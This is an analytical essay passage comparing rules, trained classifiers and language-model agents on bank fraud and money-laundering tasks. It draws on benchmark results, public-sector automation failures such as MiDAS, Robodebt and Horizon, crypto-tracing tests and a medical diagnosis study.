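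Useful and useless clues come mixed together, which probably makes it hard to know when to overrule an algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) distinguishes three influences on a judge: the recorded facts that an algorithm also uses; informative facts that go unrecorded, such as a gang tattoo; and noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. A striking but irrelevant detail can seem like a good reason to overrule the algorithm. Research cited in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, found that people also misjudge when to defer. They rely on algorithms too much when their own insight is more useful, and too little when it is less useful.

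Meehl's remedy was to count how often an expert had been right when saying that a case was different. A bank can do the same with a language model's overrides if it learns the outcomes.

### Four tasks from a bank

The table applies the five properties to four tasks.

| Task | Fixed inputs | Fixed answers | Ground truth | Stable population | Agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a name to a sanctions list | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Partly | Yes |
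| Reading an invoice | No | Yes | Yes, at once | Partly | Yes |
| Judging whether a customer's explanation is credible | No | Only if forced | Rarely | No | No |
| Spotting that an elderly customer is being coached to pay | No | Yes | Often, but late | No | Mostly |

A sanctions list names people and organisations that banks must not deal with. Software checks customers against the list by comparing names, birth dates and nationalities. The task is structured when those details settle whether the customer is the listed person. It becomes more open-ended when a customer has a common name, a different spelling and no recorded birth date, because someone must then decide where else to look.

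Invoice layouts vary widely, but the details to extract are a supplier, a date and an amount, which anyone can check against the page. Reading the invoice can't, however, establish whether the goods existed.

Suppose a customer says a €40,000 cash deposit came from selling a family car collection. An investigator could ask for receipts, look up the cars or question the buyers, but nothing in the explanation determines when to stop checking. A form can limit the answer to "credible" or "not credible", but two careful investigators may still disagree about how much proof an honest family would have kept, and launderers can learn which explanations work.

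The bank can often find out later whether a customer was coached, although the case seems just as open-ended. The decisive clue might be a whisper in the background of a phone call or an answer that sounds rehearsed, and the payment itself may look normal. But when the customer or a relative realises what happened and comes forward, the bank can count the case as one it missed. It may never get that kind of confirmation about the car collection.

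### Who made the task structured?

The main objection to the distinction is that no task is structured by nature. Simon comes close to this view when he says that problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Dawes also insists that a formula can't replace the expert who decides what to look for.

Card fraud detection shows how much preparation a structured task can take. Before a classifier could score anything, people had to decide that distance from the last purchase was worth recording. They also had to decide whether "fraud" includes a purchase by the cardholder's teenage son, or a payment that the customer authorised because a swindler lied. These are open-ended questions, and the classifier's output depends on how people answered them. Some of the dependability credited to classifiers on structured tasks therefore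 comes from human judgement.

The distinction is still useful despite this objection. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell pointed out that if all the real work were in the preparation, only the first of a series of similar tasks would count as a problem. A bank prepares the task once and then scores millions of payments, and the scoring can still go well or badly. But the objection does show that "structured" describes a task as someone has set it up for a particular period. When fraud changes, people have to redo part of the preparation.

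It also shows that a bank can create structure too easily. If the bank ruled that any deposit explained by a signed letter is credible, software could apply the rule without error, but launderers would start writing letters. Hart calls the general vice formalism. Fixing a rule's meaning in advance gives certainty, but only by prejudging cases that nobody has yet seen.

### Open-ended work that a machine can check

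Some open-ended work, such as mathematics, is easy to check. Simon noted that a mechanical proof checker provides a definite test for any solution, which is his first requirement for a well-structured problem. The search for a proof can still be as open-ended as any investigation, because the solver may borrow an analogy from another theorem or an idea from another field. AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, so open-endedness alone doesn't make language models unfit for a task.

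A reliable check makes up for an unreliable solver. If a system finds a valid proof in only 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx0.994$$

and the checker will pick out the valid proof. Without a checker, the bank can only take a vote among 100 conflicting answers, which fails when most of them are wrong. The check has a limit even in mathematics, because someone must first state the theorem in a form the computer can read, and the checker can't tell whether that statement is the one people cared about.

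Structured tasks can be hard to check too. A bail decision has few possible answers and mostly recorded inputs, but if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Angelova and colleagues had to develop special statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes. Similarly, a bank that blocks a payment or closes an alert may never learn whether it made the right decision.

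Software can't verify a judgment about someone's intent the way a proof checker verifies a proof. It can confirm that the transactions in an investigator's report exist, that the sums add up and that quotations match their sources. But a report on the €40,000 deposit could pass all these checks and still be wrong about whether the customer was laundering money.

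## Do rules and classifiers handle structured tasks well?

Card payments are a good first test of whether rules and classifiers handle structured tasks dependably, because the inputs and answers are fixed and the cardholder can usually confirm whether an answer was right. The evidence strongly favours classifiers, provided they are trained on many labelled payments. Public bodies have also relied on ordinary software to detect fraud and theft, and four of those systems, none of which involved a language model, led to false accusations against large numbers of people.

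### Classifiers against prompted language models

*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared the two kinds of system on four public datasets. CCF contains 284,807 card payments that Europeans made in September 2013. IEEE-CIS contains 590,540 real transactions with nearly 400 fields each. The other two datasets, ccFraud and PaySim, are simulated. ccFraud has seven fields, and PaySim imitates a mobile-money service. The team set aside 8,000 transactions from each dataset for testing.

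The remaining labelled data was used to train the classifiers, which included XGBoost and TabM, a recent neural network for tables. The six language models, with 12 to 120 billion parameters, were not trained on this data. Each read a description of one transaction at a time and scored the chance of fraud from 1 to 5, with a 4 or 5 counted as a flag. The table gives F1 scores, shown as a range for the six language models.

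| Dataset | Share of fraud | Language models, prompted directly | Language models, with selected fields and past cases | XGBoost | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | 0.17% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| ccFraud | 5.98% | 0.12–0.14 | 0.48–0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| IEEE-CIS | 3.50% | 0.01–0.08 | 0.35–0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| PaySim | 0.13% | 0.00 | 0.09–0.73 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Even the F1 of 0.14 is close to worthless, because a program that flagged every ccFraud transaction would score 0.11, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.06. Some of the models flagged almost every transaction. Gemma 3-27B, for example, caught 99% of the frauds at a precision of 0.06.

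The fourth column shows the models' results when the team gave them help. The team first trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to rank the fields by usefulness, and kept the top ten. For each new transaction, software then found past transactions in the same categories, such as the same card type, and picked the 20 with the most similar numbers. The prompt included those 20 transactions, each labeled as fraud or not.

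Every model improved on every dataset, and the best ones beat XGBoost on both simulations, but TabM still beat all of them on every dataset. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the language models' own reasoning, because much of the help came from the retrieved cases, which work as a simple classifier by themselves. The PaySim test contained only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the retrieved cases were frauds, and for the other two, all were genuine. All six models caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), as would a program that only counted the retrieved cases' labels. Tan and colleagues found that the Gemma models, which did best on CCF and PaySim, relied mainly on the share of frauds among the retrieved cases. They lost that advantage on IEEE-CIS, where similar transactions often had different labels.

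The language models were also too slow to screen payments in real time. Gemma 3-12B took more than a second per transaction and Qwen3-14B took between 8 and 18 seconds, while a bank has milliseconds to authorise a payment. Models this slow could only review alerts, either after the payment has gone through or while it is on hold.

### Why a row of numbers defeats a prompted model

One fraudulent payment from IEEE-CIS shows the difficulty. The description listed an amount of about $12, a credit card, a Gmail address, a missing postal address and several coded fields, such as "C1: 3.000". Without past cases, GPT-OSS-20B gave it a score of 2, reasoning that small amounts are typical of legitimate purchases and that Gmail is a reputable provider. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows how often such payments are fraudulent in this dataset. Given the 20 past cases, the model noted that most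 Gmail and credit-card payments with a C1 of 2 or more had been fraudulent, and raised its score to 4.

A classifier gets that information from hundreds of thousands of labelled rows. A prompted model has to guess it from general knowledge, which doesn't include what C1 means or which values are unusual at one bank. Language models may also do worse because they split text into chunks called tokens. A number such as 3125 can become "312" and "5", which hides its size. Adding more fields doesn't necessarily help, since Tan and colleagues got their best results from a small set of informative ones.

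The study has limits that could favor the classifiers. The two real datasets hide most field names, so the language models couldn't use what they had learned about shops or addresses. None of the language models was among the strongest available. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, the CCF test would contain about 14 frauds, so catching one more would raise recall by about seven percentage points.

Readable fields don't seem to be enough, though. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real online orders with product names, addresses, email histories and earlier orders. Of the 5,000 test orders, 480 were fraudulent. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores of 0.15 to 0.16, below the score of about 0.175 that flagging every order would have produced.

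Lin and colleagues think the models often picked out the right signals but couldn't tell how heavily to weigh them. A model may detect that the buyer's internet address is 500 km from the delivery address but be unable to judge whether that is unusual for this kind of shop. The team then trained three small models on 4,900 labelled orders, rewarding correct verdicts, and the models' F1 scores rose to about 0.35. This supports the explanation, but 0.35 is still poor. The main comparison also leaves out gradient-boosted trees, which would show whether these orders were hard to classify by any method.

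How many labelled cases does a classifier need before it wins? Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, estimated this for 18 business datasets, including credit default and customer churn. A trained model's error usually falls with the number of labelled cases $N$, roughly as $aN^{-b}+c$, where $c$ is the error that remains however much data it gets. A prompted model's error $e$ stays the same, so the two are equal at

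$$N^*=\left(\frac{a}{e-c}\right)^{1/b}$$

If $a=1$, $b=0.5$, $c=0.1$ and $e=0.2$, for example, the trained model does better than the language model after 100 cases. In 86% of Ding's comparisons, the dataset already contained enough data for the trained model to win, even though he chose the best of eight prompting set-ups after seeing the results. When the crossover fell within the observed range, it typically came at about 6% of the training data. The language models were GPT-4.1 nano and mini, which are small and cheap, so the trained model would probably need more data to beat a stronger one.

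### Frontier models and new kinds of classifier

In *VRLLM*, Visa researchers Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, to score 10,000 transactions, a tenth of which were positive cases. Visa does not disclose what a positive case is, so the task may not be fraud detection. Every frontier model had zero recall at the false-alarm rate Visa tolerates in operation, which is also undisclosed.

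The models did better than chance. GPT-6 Astra gave positive cases an average score of 0.26 and the others 0.09, and newer generations generally ranked the cases better. But a payment network needs the top of the ranking to be almost free of mistakes. Suppose it tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary payments, which would allow nine in this test. If a model gives its highest score to 30 payments and 12 of them are ordinary, even the strictest threshold produces too many false alarms, so the network can't flag anything. Coarse scores make such ties more likely, and Claude Fable 5.1 used only 114 different values for 10,000 transactions. Visa didn't give these models any similar past cases, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with Tan and colleagues' method.

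On a larger test set, Visa compared systems that had learned from labelled transactions:

| System | Recall at Visa's tolerated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6.5% |
| LightGBM, another gradient-boosting program | 8.1% |
| DCNv2, a neural network for tables | 11.8% |
| Visa's production model | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model trained on billions of Visa's records | 38.3% |
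| Production model and trained Llama, scores averaged | 45.9% |

Standard classifiers did badly, which complicates the case for them. Part of the reason may be that XGBoost treated merchant ID numbers as quantities, even though they were arbitrary labels for more than 50 million merchants. A skilled team would probably prepare the data better, but this shows how much classifiers' performance depends on that preparation.

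Second, the best single system was a language model used as a classifier. Dou and colleagues trained it to predict a 0 or 1 after each record and used the probability of the 1 as its score, rather than having it write a verdict. It did clearly worse when they replaced merchants' names with codes or discarded what it had learned from general text. Its knowledge of language therefore helped, but only after training on labelled payments. In *BoostLLM*, a 2026 paper on training language models for small tables, at least one trained language model also matched or beat XGBoost at every training size. The important difference is whether a system has learned from labelled cases, which some language models have and others haven't.

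Tabular foundation models fall between these two groups. They are neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, that can make predictions on a new table from labelled examples without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average. Their advantage was largest when data were scarce or defaults rare. At Visa, however, four such models reached only 3.2% to 6.1% recall with 800,000 transactions as examples, below even XGBoost. Gradient-boosted trees may therefore stop being the default choice for small tables before they do for large payment streams.

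Prompted language models are most competitive when there are hardly any labels. Across 32 datasets in *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini with no examples had an average AUC of 0.722, against 0.732 for a version of TabPFN-3 with 16 examples. The gap was wider on the eight datasets that appeared after the language models' training, 0.664 against 0.693, perhaps because the model had already seen some of the older ones. A bank facing a new kind of scam might have only 16 confirmed cases, so a prompted model could be useful for the first few weeks. After that, the bank should have enough labels to train something better.

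### Four systems that failed without a language model

In all of these tests, someone knew the right answers. The public bodies that used the next four systems often didn't, and they treated the software's output as the answer.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide on its own whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS took the quarterly wages that employers reported, spread them evenly over the quarter, and compared them with the weekly earnings that claimants declared. If a woman earned $10,400 in eight weeks, lost her job and truthfully declared no earnings for the other five, her wages would come to $800 a week over the 13 weeks, and she would appear to have hidden $4,000.

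The system also treated a failure to answer its questions as evidence of fraud. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes the case of Teddy Broe, who had stopped receiving benefits and no longer used his online account with the agency. The agency sent its notices to that account, charged him more than $8,000 and took his tax refunds, then admitted its mistake six months later. The law allowed penalties of 400%, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

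The state rechecked 22,427 of the computer's findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Reversals were less common but still frequent in cases where employees had played some part. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported in May that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the such cases it had reviewed that year. By August the agency had finished reviewing more than 62,000 penalties that nobody had appealed and had reversed about 44,000, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue for damages, without deciding whether their allegations were true, and the state settled for $20 million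 (State of Michigan, 2022).

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme. From 2015, its welfare agency took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had declared each fortnight. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months on benefits. The agency had previously asked employers for details, but it now expected recipients to find payslips that could be years old. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. The royal commission that reported in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

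In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a classifier to choose which applications its staff should check, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The classifier only selected cases, and officials did much of the harm afterwards, when they could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who couldn't document a small part of their own contribution. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The usual estimate then was about 26,000 affected parents, and the state has since recognised many more.

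Horizon, an accounting program that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, recorded transactions in thousands of branches from around 2000. Faults in the program could make a branch appear short of money when it was not. In a 2015 case from Dalmellington in Scotland, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The Post Office made the self-employed subpostmasters who ran its branches repay such sums and prosecuted many of them. The High Court found in 2019 that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust". About 1,000 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, according to the public inquiry's first report in 2025.

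Several different faults combined in these cases:

| System | Bad data | Wrong proxy | Reversed burden of proof | Failed appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Not the main fault | Average wages stood in for weekly wages, and a mismatch for intent | Silence counted against claimants | Many people never saw the notice |
| Robodebt | Tax totals were mostly right | Average income stood in for fortnightly income | Recipients had to find old payslips | Tribunals rejected averaging, but the agency carried on |
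| Dutch benefits | Not the main fault | Nationality stood in for risk, and missing paperwork for fraud | Parents had to document every cost | The highest administrative court backed the authority until 2019 |
| Horizon | Software faults created false shortfalls | A shortfall stood in for theft | Subpostmasters had to explain losses from records they couldn't inspect | The Post Office insisted that the system was sound |

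Better data would have helped most with Horizon and hardly at all with Robodebt, where the annual totals were largely correct. Even perfect data may not fix a wrong proxy, because the proxy measures something other than what matters. The last two columns show why the mistakes lasted so long. When an agency has to prove its accusation, asking for a payslip will often expose a false one, but when the accused person has to disprove it, a false accusation looks the same as a true one until somebody finds the paperwork.

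### Drift and missing verdicts

Failures at banks can be harder to notice. One cause is drift, a change in the cases a classifier receives after its training. In the earlier invented example, a bank's classifier catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and raises 4,995 false alarms. If fraudsters change their methods and it catches only 600, total alerts fall from 5,795 to 5,595. A manager watching the alert queue would see a drop of about 3%, while the number of missed frauds had doubled.

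Visa tested for drift by running its production model and its trained language model over eight consecutive periods without updating either. Their performance rose and fell together, so using a language model didn't remove drift. But the language model did better on merchants absent from the training data, where its recall was 18.5% lower than on a comparison group, while the production model's was 32% lower.

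Retraining is the standard remedy, but it needs correct labels, and a bank learns which cases were fraudulent mainly by investigating them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the hypothetical bank learned only about the frauds it had flagged, it would count 800 frauds, all of them caught, and conclude that its recall was 100%.

The random samples that alert systems send to analysts could correct this in principle, but they would have to be very large, because only 200 of the 994,205 unflagged payments, or about one in 5,000, are fraudulent. Investigators would have to review about 50,000 payments to find ten fraudulent ones, which would take over 8,000 hours at ten minutes per payment. For card payments, customers' disputes reveal most of the missed fraud without such a review.

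Selective labels can also make an old suspicion appear confirmed. Suppose two groups of 10,000 benefit applicants each include 200 incorrect applications, and officials check half of the first group but a tenth of the second. They will find about 100 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. A classifier that treats every unchecked application as correct will rate the first group as five times as risky and direct further checks there. More data collected the same way would only increase the classifier's confidence in that rating.

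### Should software make such predictions at all?

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think that problems of this kind are too regular to be bad luck. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they criticise systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then decide something about that person on the basis of the prediction, such as whether to grant bail. They make seven objections:

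1. A good prediction does not guarantee a good decision, because it doesn't show what the decision will change.
2. The outcome in the data often differs from the one that matters, as arrests differ from crimes.
3. The people a system judges often differ from those in its training data.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
5. Adjusting the algorithm can't fully repair unequal performance between groups.
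6. A real chance to contest decisions costs much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the system.

The four authors recognise that none of these objections is unique to software. They argue that together the objections undermine the usual justification for such systems, that they are accurate, fair and efficient. They want developers to show that a system is legitimate before using it, so that critics don't have to prove harm afterwards.

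Their argument does not cover most card fraud detection. A card classifier estimates whether a payment just attempted is genuine, and the cardholder can often settle the matter the same day. The second and fourth problems are therefore much less serious here, although fraudsters do adapt. The argument applies much better to a bank that scores customers on their risk of laundering money in future and closes accounts on that basis. MiDAS and Robodebt used fixed rules to judge past events, so they also fall outside the definition, but they suffered badly from the second and sixth problems.

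In studies since Meehl, formulas have usually matched or beaten experts. Since someone has to decide, that is a good reason to use a formula that predicts the right outcome. Most of those studies could compare both methods with a known outcome, so their results don't justify using a formula that predicts something else.

### Are these faults of use?

Defenders of rules and classifiers can answer that people caused these disasters. The software divided the wages correctly, and officials chose to treat the average as proof. This is right for much of the harm. Officials reversed the burden of proof, ignored tribunals and demanded repayment of whole years of benefits, and clerks with paper files could have done the same. The 47.5% reversal rate in Michigan's partly human cases also suggests that adding staff to a bad process leaves many of its faults in place, though the computer may have flagged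 those cases initially.

The Post Office's Horizon program is at least a partial counterexample to the claim that ordinary software handles structured tasks well. Adding up a branch's takings is about as structured as a task can be, and Horizon still got it wrong. Ordinary software is dependable only if people test it and investigate complaints, and the Post Office dismissed the complaints about Horizon.

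It also understates what automation contributed to the other failures. Michigan's agency was supposed to determine whether claimants had deliberately misled it, which is an open-ended question. It could decide thousands of cases by computer only because it compared wages instead. The rule then made the same mistake every time, like the agent in the earlier example that gets the same 100 alerts wrong on every run. Caseworkers would have made mistakes too, but some would probably have asked claimants for a payslip.

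If a rule that averages wages is merely misused, so is a language model that has to judge a row of coded numbers with no past cases for comparison, and its low scores in the fraud tests are weaker evidence against it. Either way, a bank should judge the component together with the task and data it is given. By that standard, the first step of the argument holds for card payments, where labels are plentiful and mistakes usually come to light, but not for a question about intent that someone has turned into arithmetic. For example, a bank that automatically closed every account whose deposits exceeded the customer's declared salary would close the account of an honest family that had sold its car collection, even though the subtraction was correct.

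## Are language models unreliable at open-ended investigation?

Even a good classifier leaves a bank with alerts that somebody has to investigate. The second step of the argument is that language models do this unreliably. This is harder to test than classification, because researchers need to know what a complete investigation would have found, and in most bank cases nobody knows. Stolen cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because its transfers appear in public ledgers called blockchains, where researchers can trace them long after the theft.

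### Following stolen cryptocurrency

*AMLBench* (November 2026) collects 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025, mostly thefts, with 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. Thieves typically move the money through many accounts, swap one currency for another and mix it with other people's funds. For each case, the agent starts with between one and 93 known transfers. It can use eight kinds of query, such as one that lists an account's incoming and outgoing transfers and one that suggests where a payment may have split into several. In each round, it decides which accounts to examine, whether to trace the money backwards or forwards, and whether to stop. After at most 50 rounds, it submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case.

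Precision and recall here refer to transfers labeled as laundering, rather than to frauds as in the earlier example. With GPT-6 Astra making the decisions, median precision was 95.1% and median recall was 65.6%. So in a typical case, nearly all the transfers the agent listed were labeled as laundering, but it missed about a third of the transfers with that label. The averages were lower, at 80.8% and 59.7%, because the agent did very badly in some cases.

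| Case | Relevant transfers | Share of them the agent saw | Transfers submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 100% | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 712 | 100% | 65.3% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| ATO | 51 | 100% | 333 | 15.3% | 100% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 100% | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 2.5% | 903 | 100% | 1.9% |
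| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.6% | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% |

**Stopping early.** In the three largest cases, the agent submitted its list after seeing less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers. The 50-round cap explains only part of this. The agent used 48 rounds on Bybit and 46 on PlusToken, but it stopped after 34 on Upbit, having seen about 2,700 relevant transfers, or roughly 79 a round. At that pace, another 16 rounds would have raised the share it saw from 0.6% to 0.9%, and seeing all 431,719 would have taken about 5,500 rounds. A human investigator would write a program to filter the transfers instead of reading them one page at a time. The agent's tools did not allow this, so the low recall is partly due to its tools.

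How much early stopping matters depends on how the agent reports it. A list of 1,800 transfers is useful if the investigator knows it covers only a small part of the case, but dangerous if they think it is complete. The agent has to give a reason for stopping, but the benchmark doesn't score how good that reason is. The team suggests that agents keep an explicit record of the branches they have not explored.

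In two cases, the agent found the evidence but submitted nearly every transfer instead of selecting the relevant ones. It submitted 333 of the 334 transfers in the ATO case. In the Bitpoint case, it saw about 658 transfers and submitted 648, of which 49 were relevant. About 99% of the addresses in these two submissions had no labelled link to the crime, so an exchange that froze every account listed could have frozen hundreds of unrelated accounts.

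Ordinary software could have caught these two. A rule that flagged any submission containing more than 95% of the transfers the agent had seen would have picked out ATO, Bitpoint and one other case, in which precision was 62.5%. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new cases.

The agent often left out relevant evidence that it had seen. In the BadgerDAO case, it saw all 189 relevant transfers but submitted six transfers, and the only relevant one was the clue it had started with. Across all 24 cases, it saw 84.7% of the relevant transfers on average but submitted only 59.7%. Four OpenAI models also ran three times each on three small cases, and 97.6% of the transfers that those runs missed had already appeared in the query results. So in small cases, the main difficulty is judging what belongs to the case. On Bybit, GPT-5.6 Sol saw slightly more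 of the relevant transfers than GPT-6 Astra did but submitted less than 5% of those it saw, while GPT-6 Astra submitted 52%.

Some of these omissions are defensible. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them moved no money. In the Vulcan Forged case, it left out some payments because the stolen funds had mixed with other funds and it couldn't confirm the connection. Its instructions were to exclude speculative transfers, and a careful human investigator might have done the same. These omissions lower the recall score in the same way as the BadgerDAO failure.

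### How much weight the scores can bear

GPT-6 Astra ran only once on each case in the main test, so the results provide little evidence of how consistent it is. Repeat runs suggest that consistency matters. In two runs on a case called SpankChain, it submitted the same 30 relevant transfers, but one run included 18 more irrelevant transfers than the other. That run's F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the other.

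The labels come from two earlier studies of cryptocurrency laundering, which used public reports and known addresses. If the researchers missed a relevant transfer, the agent loses precision for finding it. This may have happened in the ATO case, where the labels cover only two of the 285 addresses. The researchers may have stopped following the money sooner than the agent did. Nobody has checked the 282 unlabelled transfers on the agent's list one by one, so its true precision there could be well above 15.3%.

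All the benchmark's cases are also known incidents, whereas a bank's investigator usually has to decide whether there was a crime at all. In the earlier example, 4,995 of the 5,795 alerts are false. An agent that traces stolen money well might still invent a suspicious story about an honest family's €40,000 deposit, and this benchmark couldn't detect that mistake.

Even so, the results support a modest version of the premise. The agent does good work in most cases but fails almost completely in several, including some that are not among the biggest. A bank that looked only at the 95.1% median would not expect a result as poor as the one for Bitpoint.

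### Card fraud and types of laundering

The card-fraud agents that mapped the two clusters of purchases in the earlier example come from a 2025 project by Shuster and colleagues. They run on GPT-5 mini, a small model that is now far from the best. The team tested them on 500 payments from each of two synthetic datasets, with half of each sample fraudulent. The agents' F1 scores were 0.98 and 0.99.

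The even split between fraudulent and genuine payments partly explains these scores. On the first dataset, the system misclassified about six of the 250 genuine payments as fraudulent, or 2.4%. If it investigated every payment in that dataset, where about 0.5% are fraudulent, precision would fall to about 18%. But a bank would run it only on payments the classifier had already flagged. On the 5,795 alerts in the earlier example, a system with these error rates would classify as fraudulent 787 of the 800 frauds and about 120 of the 4,995 false alarms, raising precision from 13.8% to about 87%.

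That calculation is too generous because it assumes that false alarms are as easy to clear as random genuine payments. They are presumably harder, since a classifier raises false alarms on payments that look like fraud. Shuster and colleagues partly dealt with this in a second experiment, in which they trained a fraud detector and replaced its verdicts on the 1,500 payments nearest its threshold with the agents' verdicts. The detector's overall F1 rose by almost 9% on each dataset. Its recall rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other. This is better evidence than the balanced sample because a trained classifier could not settle these payments.

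This evidence is still about artificial fraud. A program generated the transactions, so agents that look for patterns may do well partly because the program put patterns there. The team also had no fraud expert to assess the investigations, so two other language models graded the evidence. They rated every item relevant and consistent with the rest of the report, so the grades can't separate a good investigation from a mediocre one.

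*Toward An Agentic Approach in Anti-Money Laundering Investigation for Typology Classification*, a 2026 workshop paper, addresses a narrower part of money-laundering investigators' work, identifying the method a launderer used. It covers three methods: splitting money into sums small enough to avoid attention (structuring), moving it around to hide where it came from (layering), and bringing it back into the legitimate economy (integration). One language model decides whether an account's transactions show integration. If they don't, a second model chooses between layering and structuring.

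The first model was right 99.67% of the time, the second 70.50%, and the two together 72.24%. The combined figure is so close to the second that only about 6% of the test cases can have been integration. A program that never answered "integration" would therefore have been right about 94% of the time on the first question, which makes 99.67% less impressive. A coin toss would be right half the time on the second question.

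A single language model deciding among all three methods got only 22.89% right, worse than guessing. Splitting the question between two models and training the second one more than tripled the accuracy, and the pair beat traditional classifiers by 7 to 12 percentage points. But they succeeded because the task was made more structured. The models had a fixed window of transactions and three permitted answers, so neither had to decide what to look for or when to stop. The study therefore provides little evidence about open-ended investigation, despite its title.

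### Doctors and models on the same cases

The best evidence against the premise comes from medicine. Diagnosis is open-ended, like a fraud investigation, because the doctor chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

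*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The physician or system first saw two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever and respiratory failure. Another language model had the full case file and revealed findings only in response to specific requests. An order for "blood work" was too vague; the request had to name a test. If the published case didn't include that test, the model made up a result that fit the rest of the file. At the end, a separate model compared the diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

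MAI-DxO runs one language model in five roles, which include ranking the most likely diseases, choosing tests to distinguish between them, arguing against the leading diagnosis and vetoing expensive tests that would add little. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% with only a short prompt, and the five roles raised this to just 79.9%. They mainly cut the estimated cost per case, from $7,850 to $2,397. Most of the diagnostic skill therefore seems to come from the model, while the roles make its investigation more disciplined.

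The comparison is harder on physicians than everyday practice is. They were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists, who could confer. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 percentage points.

### What simulated cases leave out

Every published case has a diagnosis that doctors eventually worked out, whereas most fraud alerts concern people who have done nothing wrong. A system that is excellent at diagnosing patients who are certainly ill may be poor at recognising healthy ones, and a bank would need the equivalent of that second skill in most of its cases.

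The model playing the hospital also answers specific questions accurately from the patient's file. In financial crime, by contrast, a launderer prepares false invoices, and an elderly victim may repeat what a swindler has told her to say. Real patients forget and mislead too, but they seldom make up symptoms to deceive the doctor.

Before the simulation begins, doctors have already examined the patient, noticed what was odd and written it down in clinical language. Dawes thought that choosing and coding information was what experts did best, and here human experts have done much of this for both sides. The equivalent at a bank would be a file in which someone had already noted the whisper in the background of the phone call.

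The made-up test results raise another doubt, because the model that invents them knows the diagnosis and could bias them towards it. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers objected to eight and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. Language models might also remember published cases from their training. To test for this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training ended.

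Finally, nobody in the simulation receives treatment. As EconoTimes points out, the scores do not show whether the system would improve decisions or patients' health in a hospital. An unsure physician can treat the most likely disease and watch what happens, but the test does not allow this.

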